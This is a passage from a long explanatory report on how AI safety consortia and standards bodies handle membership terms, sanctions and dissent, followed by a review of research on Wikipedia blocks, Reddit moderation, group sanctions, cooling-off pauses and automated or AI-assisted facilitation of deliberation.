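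Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but they had to sign an amendment. Under it, members may publicly describe the consortium only in a set paragraph, which includes a statement that NIST does not endorse any product. They can repost NIST's own announcements, but must send NIST any outside article, such as an op-ed, in draft for clearance. If a member goes beyond the approved wording, NIST "will take appropriate action", which it does not specify.

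This is partly ordinary caution, since a government laboratory doesn't want a start-up to advertise its chatbot as NIST-approved, and a fixed paragraph easily prevents that. But the restriction also covers criticism. A member who thinks a task group has ignored a serious objection can't say so publicly without asking NIST first. Since NIST publishes few records of its own, the disagreement could go unreported.

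NIST had already changed the terms in March 2025, when it sent members an updated agreement with instructions for its partner scientists to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. The change followed a shift in government policy, and there's no sign that any member had misbehaved.

A new term of this kind is not a sanction, because nobody has to have broken a rule, but it can have the same result. For example, a small charity might have joined in 2024 to work on fairness in hiring software, and might pay for its research by writing about it in newspapers. The first change removes its subject and the second restricts its writing about the group. If it declines to sign, it loses its place and is recorded only as having chosen not to continue. An official who wanted to remove a troublesome critic would find this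 much easier than a ban, which requires an accusation and perhaps a hearing.

Unlike a banned person, the charity can stay by accepting the terms. If it leaves, it does so without an accusation against its name. These advantages help the charity, but not the people who wanted to hear its objections.

NIST's membership list had about 190 names when the agency updated it in October 2026, roughly 90 fewer than the earlier total. NIST gives no reason for the drop. Some members may have refused the new terms, but others may have merged, lost interest or not yet returned the paperwork. The amendment has not driven out critics in general, since several organisations that often criticise AI developers are still on the list, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. If NIST published the names of organisations that declined to sign, and any reasons they wished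 to give, that would help explain the drop.

A fair test of a change of terms is whether it addresses conduct that was stopping the group from working. The requirement to deny any product endorsement easily passes. It is less clear what disruption NIST prevents by checking a member's op-ed.

### A proposed Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to set up a body with a more ambitious role than the Forum's. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body, funded by industry and overseen by the government, that would test the most advanced models before release. Its staff would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, Scripps News reported.

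*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

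Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They described plans to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US government already has a centre that tests models, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

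ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached two former White House officials about leading the new body. Sriram Krishnan had advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar had directed the White House science office under Joe Biden. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, is the fullest summary of the plans. It also lists the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as a possible leader and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, as a possible scientific adviser. Some people on the list had not been contacted. Choosing one official from each party would be a sensible way to reassure politicians, but neither would be neutral as Swire was supposed to be, because three of the companies under scrutiny would have hired them.

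Meta objects to the whole idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it in a phone call, and Meta prefers that each developer take responsibility for its own products. Models from Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be among the first assessed, but the Authority's standards might cover them later if they became capable enough. Meta would then be subject to rules that three competitors had written, and it is reasonable to object to that, whatever one thinks of Meta's position on safety.

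Smaller companies have a similar complaint. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for rules but asked who would get to write them.

### The power to fine, suspend and bar

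Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms, as his model. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. It can impose similar penalties on individual brokers, and anyone it bars can no longer work for any firm under its authority. Its guidelines call for heavier penalties for repeat offenders, which is also a form of graduated sanctions.

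FINRA's penalties work because member firms can't practically leave. US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resigned to avoid a fine would have to close that part of its business. By contrast, the advertisers in the Do Not Track group could leave and carry on as before.

A firm or broker can appeal a FINRA decision within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had been able to review the decision, because expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business before any government review.

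| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to belong | Most US firms that sell securities to the public | Undecided; no law requires a developer to join |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves its rules and can review its penalties | None planned |
| Penalties for a company | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Penalties for an individual | Fines, suspension, a bar from the industry | Not announced |
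| Appeals | Within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a court | Not announced |

By early December 2026 the three companies did not appear to have launched the Authority or published its rules, so the gaps in the table may only mean that they have not finished. But finishing the rules would not make membership compulsory, because three companies can't do that by agreement.

Without it, the Authority could still publish the name of a company that broke its standards, or withdraw its approval of an auditor who had been too lenient. These penalties would hurt more if customers, insurers or government buyers began to insist on the Authority's approval, because a company that lost it would lose business. But the Authority would then control something developers need to compete, so the exception in the 1985 case would start to apply and Gomez's complaint would be much stronger. An expelled developer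 would want to appeal to someone who didn't work for its rivals.

On September 29, Meta signed a separate voluntary accord with President Trump, together with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. Under it, each company should establish internal controls, have its own team check them, hire an outside auditor and let an independent committee of its board supervise the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

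The accord conflicts less with Meta's position than the Authority does, because under it each company mostly supervises itself. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, CNA reported. Specific dates make a failure easy to notice, but it is again unclear what happens to a company that misses one. Expelling it from a voluntary accord would only release it from its promises.

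Congress could compel companies to accept oversight, which consortia cannot do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If any of these bills became law, a developer could no longer escape scrutiny by leaving an industry body, and might stay to influence the standards. None had passed by early December.

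### Leaving in protest

Members can also impose their own sanction by leaving. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 and later opened it to researchers and campaign groups.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an increasingly small role in the Partnership. It had joined hoping to influence how companies behaved, but it did not find that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or persuaded them to consult civil society systematically. By then Access Now was also campaigning for a ban on facial recognition used for mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to join that campaign because its members included companies that had developed the technology.

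Access Now's complaint was about results, so a code of conduct would not have helped. Nobody had insulted the group or stopped it from speaking, but after making its arguments it concluded that the companies were not listening. Its account is one member's impression, and other campaign groups stayed, perhaps because they had seen more progress or valued the access. Even so, the letter gave outsiders an assessment of the consortium's influence by a member with no reason to flatter it, which consortia's own reports rarely provide.

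The resignation put much less pressure on companies than the advertisers' withdrawal from the Do Not Track group did. It left the companies with one fewer critic in the Partnership, and some may have been relieved. The Partnership continued its work and was on NIST's list of consortium members in October 2026. Under NIST's current terms, a member that wanted to publish a similar assessment of the consortium would first have to get the agency's approval or resign.

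## What studies of blocks, removals and group sanctions found

AI safety bodies and standards groups suspend or expel so few people that nobody can tell from their records how well these measures usually work. Moderators on Wikipedia and Reddit have sanctioned thousands of people, and researchers have studied what those people did next. In most of these studies, the moderators chose whom to sanction and how severely, so it is easier to tell what tends to follow a sanction than what the sanction caused.

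### First blocks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors argue about articles on public talk pages, and elected moderators can block someone from editing for a fixed time. The stated purpose of these temporary blocks is to deter people from repeating the offence while leaving them free to return. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) examined how often blocks achieve this.

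The researchers began with 104,245 blocks of 72,332 users. To exclude vandals and accounts created only to cause trouble, they kept people whose first block was for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring, in which editors repeatedly undo one another's changes. Each person also had to have been active for at least a month and written at least eight comments, which left 6,026 editors. The median block lasts one day.

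Within six months of their first block, 30 percent of these editors had stopped commenting for good, and a third of those who stopped did so during the block. Some would have left anyway. But editors were more likely to leave in the month they were blocked than others who had been on the site equally long, including those blocked earlier.

The researchers then paired each editor who left during a first block with one who was first blocked at about the same time but stayed for at least six more months. Those who left had been less active and had received comments from a wider range of people, perhaps because they had no close circle on the site. Among similar pairs of editors with no blocks, those who left had been about as active as those who stayed.

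To study reoffending, the researchers matched each reoffender with an editor who was never blocked again, despite making at least as many contributions after the first block as the reoffender had made between two blocks. This accounted for busy editors having more opportunities to break a rule. Reoffenders had been more active before their first block and had longer exchanges with fewer people. Heavily involved editors were less likely to leave during a block but more likely to reoffend.

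These patterns are too weak to predict much about an individual editor. A program that used an editor's activity and time on the site could distinguish editors who left from those who stayed 66 percent of the time, and those who reoffended from those who reformed about 61 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers advised against using the program to help moderators make decisions.

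### Two figures for reoffending

The paper's figures for how many people reoffend within six months are inconsistent. The introduction gives 18 percent of "established members". It adds the 30 percent who left and concludes that nearly half of first-time offenders either reoffend or leave. The body gives 38.5 percent of all editors selected for the study, including 15.4 percent who reoffended within a week.

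A difference in samples is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the paper gives the same figure of 30 percent for those who left in both places and does not define "established members" as a smaller group. It is also hard to believe that the 18 percent excludes people who reoffended and then left. That would mean about 20.5 percent of the editors did both, but only about 20 percent left after their first block had ended, so practically all of them would have had to receive a second block before leaving.

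The higher figure is safer to use because the paper states whom it covers and how the researchers measured it. If 38.5 percent reoffended and 30 percent left, between 31.5 and 61.5 percent did neither, depending on how many did both. The study therefore doesn't show whether most people return after a first block and behave.

A second block is also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because some people break rules without getting caught and some moderators punish people who haven't broken any. Croatian Wikipedia long had no written blocking policy, and an editor interviewed for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) recalled that an administrator there blocked someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias. If that person kept quiet afterwards, a researcher counting second blocks would record the first block as a success.

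### Longer blocks, apologies and early release

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found no significant difference in reoffending between people blocked for up to a day and people blocked for longer. However, 30 percent of those with longer blocks left within a month, compared with 24 percent of those with shorter ones. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how active the editors were and how long they had been on the site.

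Taken at face value, the result means that a community loses members by giving longer blocks and gains nothing in return. But moderators choose the length, and they may give longer blocks to people they expect to reoffend. Longer blocks could then deter reoffending without the comparison showing it, because they would only bring the worst offenders down to the same rate as everyone else. The comparison also divides blocks into those shorter and longer than one day, so it is a poor guide to Tim Peters's three months, let alone Said Achmiz's three years.

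The researchers had no survey of whether people thought their blocks were fair, so they looked for signs in the messages people sent to moderators while blocked. About 45 percent of the people in this comparison reoffended. The rate was lower among those who apologised and higher among those who asked challenging questions, such as which policy they had violated. People who used words like "unjust" or "unfounded" also reoffended somewhat more, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not persist when the researchers compared editors of similar age and activity.

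The evidence on perceived fairness is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A challenging question is an ambiguous sign, because someone who asks which rule they broke may simply want to know. Peters asked the Python council for links to his offending posts, and a program of this kind might well have counted the request as defiance.

Early release had the clearest association with good behaviour. Moderators shortened the blocks of 15 percent of users, typically by 22 hours, and these users were significantly less likely to reoffend. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that winning an appeal persuades people that the system is fair. They think it unlikely that moderators were just correcting mistaken blocks, because people who apologised were more likely to win their appeals.

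But that fact supports another explanation, that people who win their appeals might have behaved well even if they had served the last 22 hours of their blocks. Wikipedia's moderators usually grant an appeal when someone admits fault and convincingly promises not to repeat it. To tell the two explanations apart, moderators would have to grant equally convincing appeals at random, which few would be willing to do.

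Leaving offenders alone can also drive other participants away. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) reports that in all six language editions examined, editors were more likely to leave after receiving a toxic comment, however many contributions they had made. Experienced editors ordinarily have a small risk of leaving, at 0.7 percent after the hundredth contribution on English Wikipedia. Neither study shows whether a typical block keeps more people than it loses, a question on which LessWrong's moderators and their critics also disagreed.

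### Removing a comment on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators remove comments that are hostile or don't challenge the original post, usually with a public reply that explains how to appeal. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. Moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018.

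It is hard to tell whether removing a comment improves the commenter's behaviour, because people often write their worst comment when they are angriest and would calm down anyway. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, used delays in moderation to address this problem. About 40 percent of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared the last comment each of these people wrote before the removal with the first one they wrote after it.

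They then matched each person with someone whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. Suppose the first person's comment disappeared after three hours and the second person's after three and a half. The researchers compared the second person's comments on either side of the three-hour mark, when nothing had happened to them yet. Any change there had to come from the passage of time, so they subtracted it:

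effect of removal = (after − before, comment removed) − (after − before, comment still up)

With invented numbers, if rule-breaking fell from 20 to 12 percent in the first group and from 20 to 19 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be a drop of 7 percentage points.

The results came from 775 removals where the users were also commenting in other threads and 1,139 where they continued in the same thread. In both cases, users whose comments were removed were less likely than the comparison group to break a rule in their next comment, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers found no convincing effect on swearing, on how well other users received the comments or on how often people changed someone's mind.

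A simpler before-and-after analysis of 2,752 removals found less rule-breaking and swearing afterward, and more frequent and persuasive comments. Most of these improvements didn't appear in the stricter comparison, which covered different people, so a moderator who only watches people improve after a warning will probably give the warning too much credit.

The stricter method covers only one comment after the removal, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. It also leaves out everyone who quit, and users who had comments removed quit somewhat more often than others. Some of those who quit may have returned under new names. ChangeMyView is unusually well run, and its members share a clear goal. The researchers describe their work as exploratory, partly because they dropped five of their original measures after reviewers' comments.

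Even after having a comment removed, people broke more rules in the same thread than elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore ask whether moderators should temporarily exclude some people from only that thread. This would restrict them less than a suspension from the whole forum and give them a chance to show that they can behave elsewhere.

### Explanations and appeals

Earlier research generally favoured explaining removals. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, suggest that the explanation's length and who it appears to come from also matter. They examined 11.8 million moderation messages sent to Reddit users from 2021 to 2025 and estimated whether each user then withdrew, had a high rate of further removals, or did neither, which they called compliance.

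Longer messages were associated with more repeated rule-breaking, but messages that gave reasons for the decision were associated with less of it. The association with length was weak for account problems, such as having too low a reputation score to post, and nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content. A short message that gives the reason, unlike the Python council's ten charges against Peters, would fit both results, though the researchers did not test one directly.

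People complied most often after messages from automated accounts. They withdrew most often after messages from a moderator team's shared account, perhaps because they could not tell whom to argue with. The average estimated probability of withdrawal after a shared-account message was 8.5 percentage points higher than after an automated message, but only 1.3 points higher than after a message from an individual moderator.

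The comparison between automated accounts and shared team accounts is weaker than it looks because the two handle different problems. More than half of the automated accounts' messages concerned account problems, which often need only patience. About 0.5 percent concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7 percent for shared team accounts. The difference in outcomes persisted when Zhou and colleagues compared messages about the same broad type of violation, but people may still handle the harder cases within each type. The findings on language are also fragile. Of 480 tests of whether a style of message worked differently in different situations, 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

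The best evidence on appeals comes from *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), which reports a randomised experiment with the moderators of r/pics, a Reddit forum with more than 29 million members. For four months, half of the banned people who appealed used the usual system and wrote directly to the moderators. The other half, chosen at random, first had to answer questions about what they had done and how they understood the forum's rules.

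About 70 percent of people in the new system gave up, including 91 percent of those whose appeals used toxic language. Moderators granted roughly as many appeals as under the old system, which suggests that most of those who gave up would have lost. But some of them may have had a good case, if the extra answers helped other people win appeals they would otherwise have lost.

The IETF restricts requests to return from a suspension partly to avoid overload. Atreja and colleagues show that a group can reduce the work more gently by asking people who appeal to answer questions, while still having someone read every completed appeal. In a small group this would save little work, but the answers would help whoever decides the appeal.

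### When the whole group pays

Sanctioning a whole community, like expelling a company, also affects people who did nothing wrong. In a "quarantine", one of the milder sanctions, Reddit hides a community from searches and recommendations and shows visitors a warning page, but members can still post.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in 2018 and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in 2019. They compared the six months before and after each quarantine, using 100 related communities for each forum to account for wider trends on Reddit. The number of newcomers fell by 79.5 percent in r/TheRedPill and 58 percent in r/The_Donald. Total posting halved in r/TheRedPill but hardly changed in r/The_Donald.

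Reddit had hoped that quarantining a community would make its members reconsider, but a study that counted words from fixed lists found that existing members used misogynistic or racist words as often as before. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) found that toxicity in r/The_Donald fell sharply at first, but returned to its earlier level after about six months and then exceeded it. Whether a quarantine appears to have worked can therefore depend on whether toxicity is measured after one month or seven.

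Reddit banned r/The_Donald in June 2020, along with about 2,000 other communities. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed regular members of the 15 most popular banned communities. Of these members, 15.6 percent left Reddit, compared with about 2 percent of regular users in a comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1 percent less toxic on average, but 5 percent of users became more than 70 percent more toxic. These more toxic users mostly did not post more or attract more attention than before.

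*The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which describes a dataset on such sanctions, notes that many members of some communities banned from Reddit re-created them on Voat, a similar site, often using the same usernames. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimates that after Reddit banned two other anti-feminist forums, 67 more of their former members than expected posted in a forum for people trying to leave such movements.

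In these cases a company punished communities on its own site, but no single company controls the Fediverse, a network of independently run social-media servers. An administrator who objects to what comes from another server can disconnect from it, and the two servers' users can then no longer exchange messages. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) studied 214 disconnections. It followed accounts that had exchanged messages with the other server before the disconnection, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them, and matched each with a similar unaffected account.

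A typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, a 21 percent drop, while the account it was matched with posted 22.8 times a week. The researchers detected no change in activity on the blocking servers and no change in toxicity on either group of servers.

The study is too small to show that disconnecting does no harm to the blocking servers' own users. The best estimate for the blocking servers was a fall of about 8 percent, and the data were compatible with anything from a 22 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. Colglazier and colleagues also urge caution in generalising, because administrators don't choose servers to block at random and may avoid blocking those their users value.

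Toxicity stayed the same on the blocked servers, which isn't surprising because the software doesn't notify users of a disconnection or give them a reason. Engineers at an expelled company would at least know that something had happened. Post counts also cannot measure the warnings that a consortium loses when it expels a company.

### A working group of thirty named experts

Members of a working group of thirty experts probably have more in common with Wikipedia's heavily involved editors, who tended to stay after a block and to reoffend, than with Reddit users. If the pattern holds, a chair can worry a little less that a short suspension will drive a committed expert away, but can't count on it to change their behaviour. It might not hold, because an employer that sends a delegate to a standards meeting can also decide whether they return.

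Named experts can't easily return under another identity, so a sanction is harder to evade and its effects are easier to follow. They also have more to lose. A Reddit user whose comment is removed loses a few minutes' work under an invented name, whereas an expert may have to explain a suspension to an employer or a future co-author. The expert might comply more readily, or might fight the decision for months to protect their reputation, as Peters did. Studies of pseudonymous users can't show which is more likely.

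The offences differ too. Toxicity scores and lists of hateful words would miss the polite member in the invented working group who objects to every draft of a cybersecurity test. The Wikipedia study comes closest to her case because it includes edit warring and disruptive editing, but it doesn't report separate results for them. None of this research shows whether a suspension stops obstruction, which can harm a standards group more than insults do.

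The theory behind graduated sanctions fits a small working group better than Reddit in one respect. Chandrasekharan and colleagues quote Elinor Ostrom, who recommended graduated punishments for settings where those imposing them "know a great deal about the personal circumstances" of the others. A chair who has worked with someone for three years may know that they are ill, or that their employer has just cancelled their project. Reddit's moderators rarely know such things, so weak results there are not strong evidence against graduated sanctions in a working group.

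Knowing people well can also make a chair unfair. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied software that flags possibly damaging edits for moderators on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Flagged edits were more likely to be undone, and the increase was greatest for established editors, which suggests that moderators had been scrutinizing them less than newcomers. In a group where everyone is established, a chair may excuse the most eminent member. Counting how often each person reopens a settled question would make this harder.

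Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied only blocked users, not the people who witnessed the blocks. That is a reasonable place to start on a site with millions of users. But when a chair suspends one member of a group of thirty, the other 29 all know the person and may have to take sides.

Small groups can't fill these gaps from their own experience. A researcher would need about 850 suspensions of each length to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 24 versus 30 percent of people leaving. Fedora, for example, issued four suspensions in six years. Several organisations would have to agree on what counts as reoffending, then pool their records over a long period.

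## What studies of prevention, pauses and facilitation found

Researchers can test ways of preventing trouble more rigorously than they can test suspensions. Few moderators would suspend people at random, but many will let a researcher show a message to half their users and compare the two halves.

### Guidance while people write

Reddit's Post Guidance feature checks a post while someone is writing it. Moderators set the rules, for example that every title in a question-and-answer forum must end with a question mark. When a draft breaks a rule, the software shows the writer a message and can block the post from being submitted.

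*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a 63-day test of the feature in 2023, covering 97,616 people in 33 communities. The four researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the guidance. Two of the researchers worked at Reddit.

| Outcome | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
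| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People with guidance submitted fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. Reddit's automatic filter removed about 35 percent fewer of their contributions, and other users reported their posts 9 percent less often. Their posts also received 29 percent more comments and 36 percent more upvotes. This extra engagement would probably shrink if everyone had the guidance, because posts compete for the same readers. The guidance did not make people visit a community or contribute to it more often.

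Human moderators removed about as many contributions from the guidance group as from the other group. Fewer people in the guidance group submitted anything, so those who did had about 18 percent more removals each. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users learned from the messages how to get around the rules, for instance by adding punctuation to a forbidden word. The increase could also have occurred without any intent to evade the rules, because someone who adds a missing question mark to an off-topic post will get it past the software, and a moderator will then remove it.

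The researchers think the feature mainly helps people who break rules because they don't know them, and may help people who break them deliberately. The theory behind graduated sanctions has the same limitation.

A standards group could borrow the idea by asking anyone who wants to reopen a settled point to fill in a short form naming the earlier answer they think is wrong. A newcomer might then discover that the group had already dealt with the point. The form probably wouldn't stop the invented delegate who objects to every draft of a cybersecurity test, but the chair would have her answers in writing.

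### Showing people the rules

A much simpler measure is to display the rules where people are about to comment. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested this with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers. The message, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and added that the forum's 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

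The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of scientific papers over 29 days. Software placed the message at the top of some discussions. The moderators changed the forum's code so they could not see which discussions had it, since knowing might have made them stricter or more lenient.

Displaying the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply by about 8 percentage points, from about 52.5 percent to about 61 percent. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average, although some people had worried that strict rules would scare newcomers off. The extra comments could still increase the moderators' workload. If a discussion would have had 100 comments from newcomers without the rules displayed, moderators would have removed about 48 of them. With the rules displayed, it would have had 170, and they would have removed about 66.

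Matias could observe only people who commented, so he can't tell whether the message improved anyone's behaviour or attracted better-behaved people. The difference hardly matters to a forum that wants more newcomers, but it matters more to a working group with a fixed membership, which can benefit only if existing members change their behaviour.

General appeals to good behaviour may be less effective. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people before they entered an imitation social-media feed. One message tried to cool down negative emotions, and another encouraged empathy. None of the seven significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message was more specific, and moderators enforced it, but the two studies measured different behaviour, so the comparison is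 only suggestive.

### Ten minutes or a day to cool off

Economists have studied pauses with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, partly because they are angry at the unfairness, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play once for €10. In half of the pairs, the second player could respond to the offer immediately. In the other half, the second player spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire between seeing the offer and responding.

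In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a larger version online with 1,250 people. The first player could offer only half or a fifth of the total. The second player responded, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some pairs played for cash. To imitate high stakes, the researchers had the others play for lottery tickets with the same average value and a small chance of winning €500.

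| Experiment and offer | Rejected without a pause | Rejected after a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, €1 of €10 | 100% | 34% |
| Grimm and Mengel, €2 of €10 | 84% | 25% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10 in cash | 43% | 39% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10 in lottery tickets | 28% | 21% |

A ten-minute wait therefore appeared to reduce rejections far more than a 24-hour wait. After the longer wait, rejections fell from 40 to 37 in the online cash game and from 31 to 23 in the lottery game. Only the fall in the lottery game was statistically significant. Everyone playing online waited the same 24 hours, so even this fall might have come partly from getting a second chance to answer.

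The results may differ because the students had not yet answered when their pause began, whereas the online players had already said no and may have wanted to be consistent. If so, a chair would do better to call a break before people commit themselves, perhaps between presenting a contested draft and inviting comments on it. However, only 42 students in the Maastricht experiment responded after a delay, and not all of them received a low offer.

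It is also debatable whether accepting a bad offer is an improvement. The first player in Maastricht would have earned the most by offering €1 with the delay and €5 without it, so the delay gave people a reason to make less fair proposals. Similarly, a dissenter who comes back calmer from a break may accept a draft that still has the flaw they objected to.

### Why Wikipedia rejects cool-down blocks

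Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators should not block someone solely to calm them down, because this often has the opposite effect. They may still block an angry editor to stop them from disrupting the site.

The policy is compatible with the bargaining experiments. The students in Maastricht all knew about the delay before they started, and it didn't imply that any of them had done something wrong. A block singles out an editor in public and stays in a log that anyone can read. The editor may also have to watch other people continue the argument. A blocked editor therefore has a new reason to be angry, as Tim Peters did when the Python council suspended him after he had already left the argument.

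Neither bargaining experiment tested a cooling-off period in an expert working group, where members know one another and may have been arguing for months. A group that meets every two weeks already has long pauses, so another week might add little except delay, which would suit a delegate whose employer wanted the standard to be late. A ten-minute break during a heated meeting causes much less delay, and the chair can give it to everyone.

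### A queue instead of a moderator

Stanford University's online deliberation platform holds video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. Its developers describe it in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, October 2026). Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that everybody can see. Each speaker gets 45 seconds and can then rejoin at the back, so if ten people keep joining, each speaks once every seven and a half minutes. Someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds.

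The software prompts people to speak if they have been quiet for about three minutes. Any participant can also call a private vote on moving to the next topic. The vote passes if more than half of those voting, and at least two people, agree.

These rules restrain a person who talks too much without anyone accusing them of anything, as slow mode does on the Python forum. They also let a majority move on before the group has dealt with a dissenter's objection, which the IETF's rough consensus is meant to prevent.

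The platform also has a procedure for abuse. Software scores a live transcript for toxicity and checks it against a list of words, and participants can report one another. If the complaint is about abuse or straying off-topic, the software polls everyone in the room except the accused person and anyone who reported them. A human supervisor then sees the result and decides whether to message the person, mute them temporarily or block them from the platform. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, but Gelauff and colleagues don't report how often supervisors took any of these steps.

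A Finnish experiment compared the platform with human moderators. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, describe how organisers recruited 671 people from a random sample of the population and assigned them at random to one of three settings:

- a meeting in person with a human moderator
- a Zoom meeting with a human moderator
- an online meeting with automated moderation

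Groups of about ten discussed drug policy and fuel taxes. In all three settings, people learned about the subjects, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. The amount of change differed only slightly between settings. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, a summary by one of the organisers, adds that participants had similar experiences in each setting and that the automated version cost considerably less. According to Gelauff and colleagues, an audio-only experiment in Nepal mostly confirmed these findings.

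A queue and a timer may therefore replace much of what a moderator does in a civil discussion among strangers. But the Finnish researchers measured opinions and knowledge, not how well each kind of moderation dealt with a difficult person. Participants on the platform also don't have to reach agreement. A speaking queue can't judge whether a group has answered an objection, as the chair of a standards group has to.

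### AI that drafts a compromise

The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind researchers, does try to find agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews what it can and cannot do. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper helped develop the machine, so the review is not independent.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes. The members see the leading statements, vote on them and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce a revised set of statements, and the members vote again.

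In the original experiments, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The developers found the same movement towards agreement on certain topics in a representative sample of the UK public. The system at first gave majority and minority views proportional weight, but gave minorities extra weight after processing their criticisms.

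Tessler and colleagues point out that adding up how strongly people like each statement, instead of using rankings, would reward anyone who exaggerated. With a ranking, a person who detests a statement can only put it last, which offers some protection against bad faith. The extra weight for critics could undo part of this protection, because a delegate who wanted to weaken every draft would only need to write a lot of criticism.

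The experiments also ended with a statement that committed nobody to anything. The chairs of the EU Code of Practice had a harder task when they turned hundreds of submissions into a text, because companies then had to decide whether to sign it.

### AI that joins in or helps people prepare

A facilitator who contributes arguments can broaden the range of arguments in a discussion but may also annoy participants. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on this, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and introduced a missing one after two, five and eight minutes.

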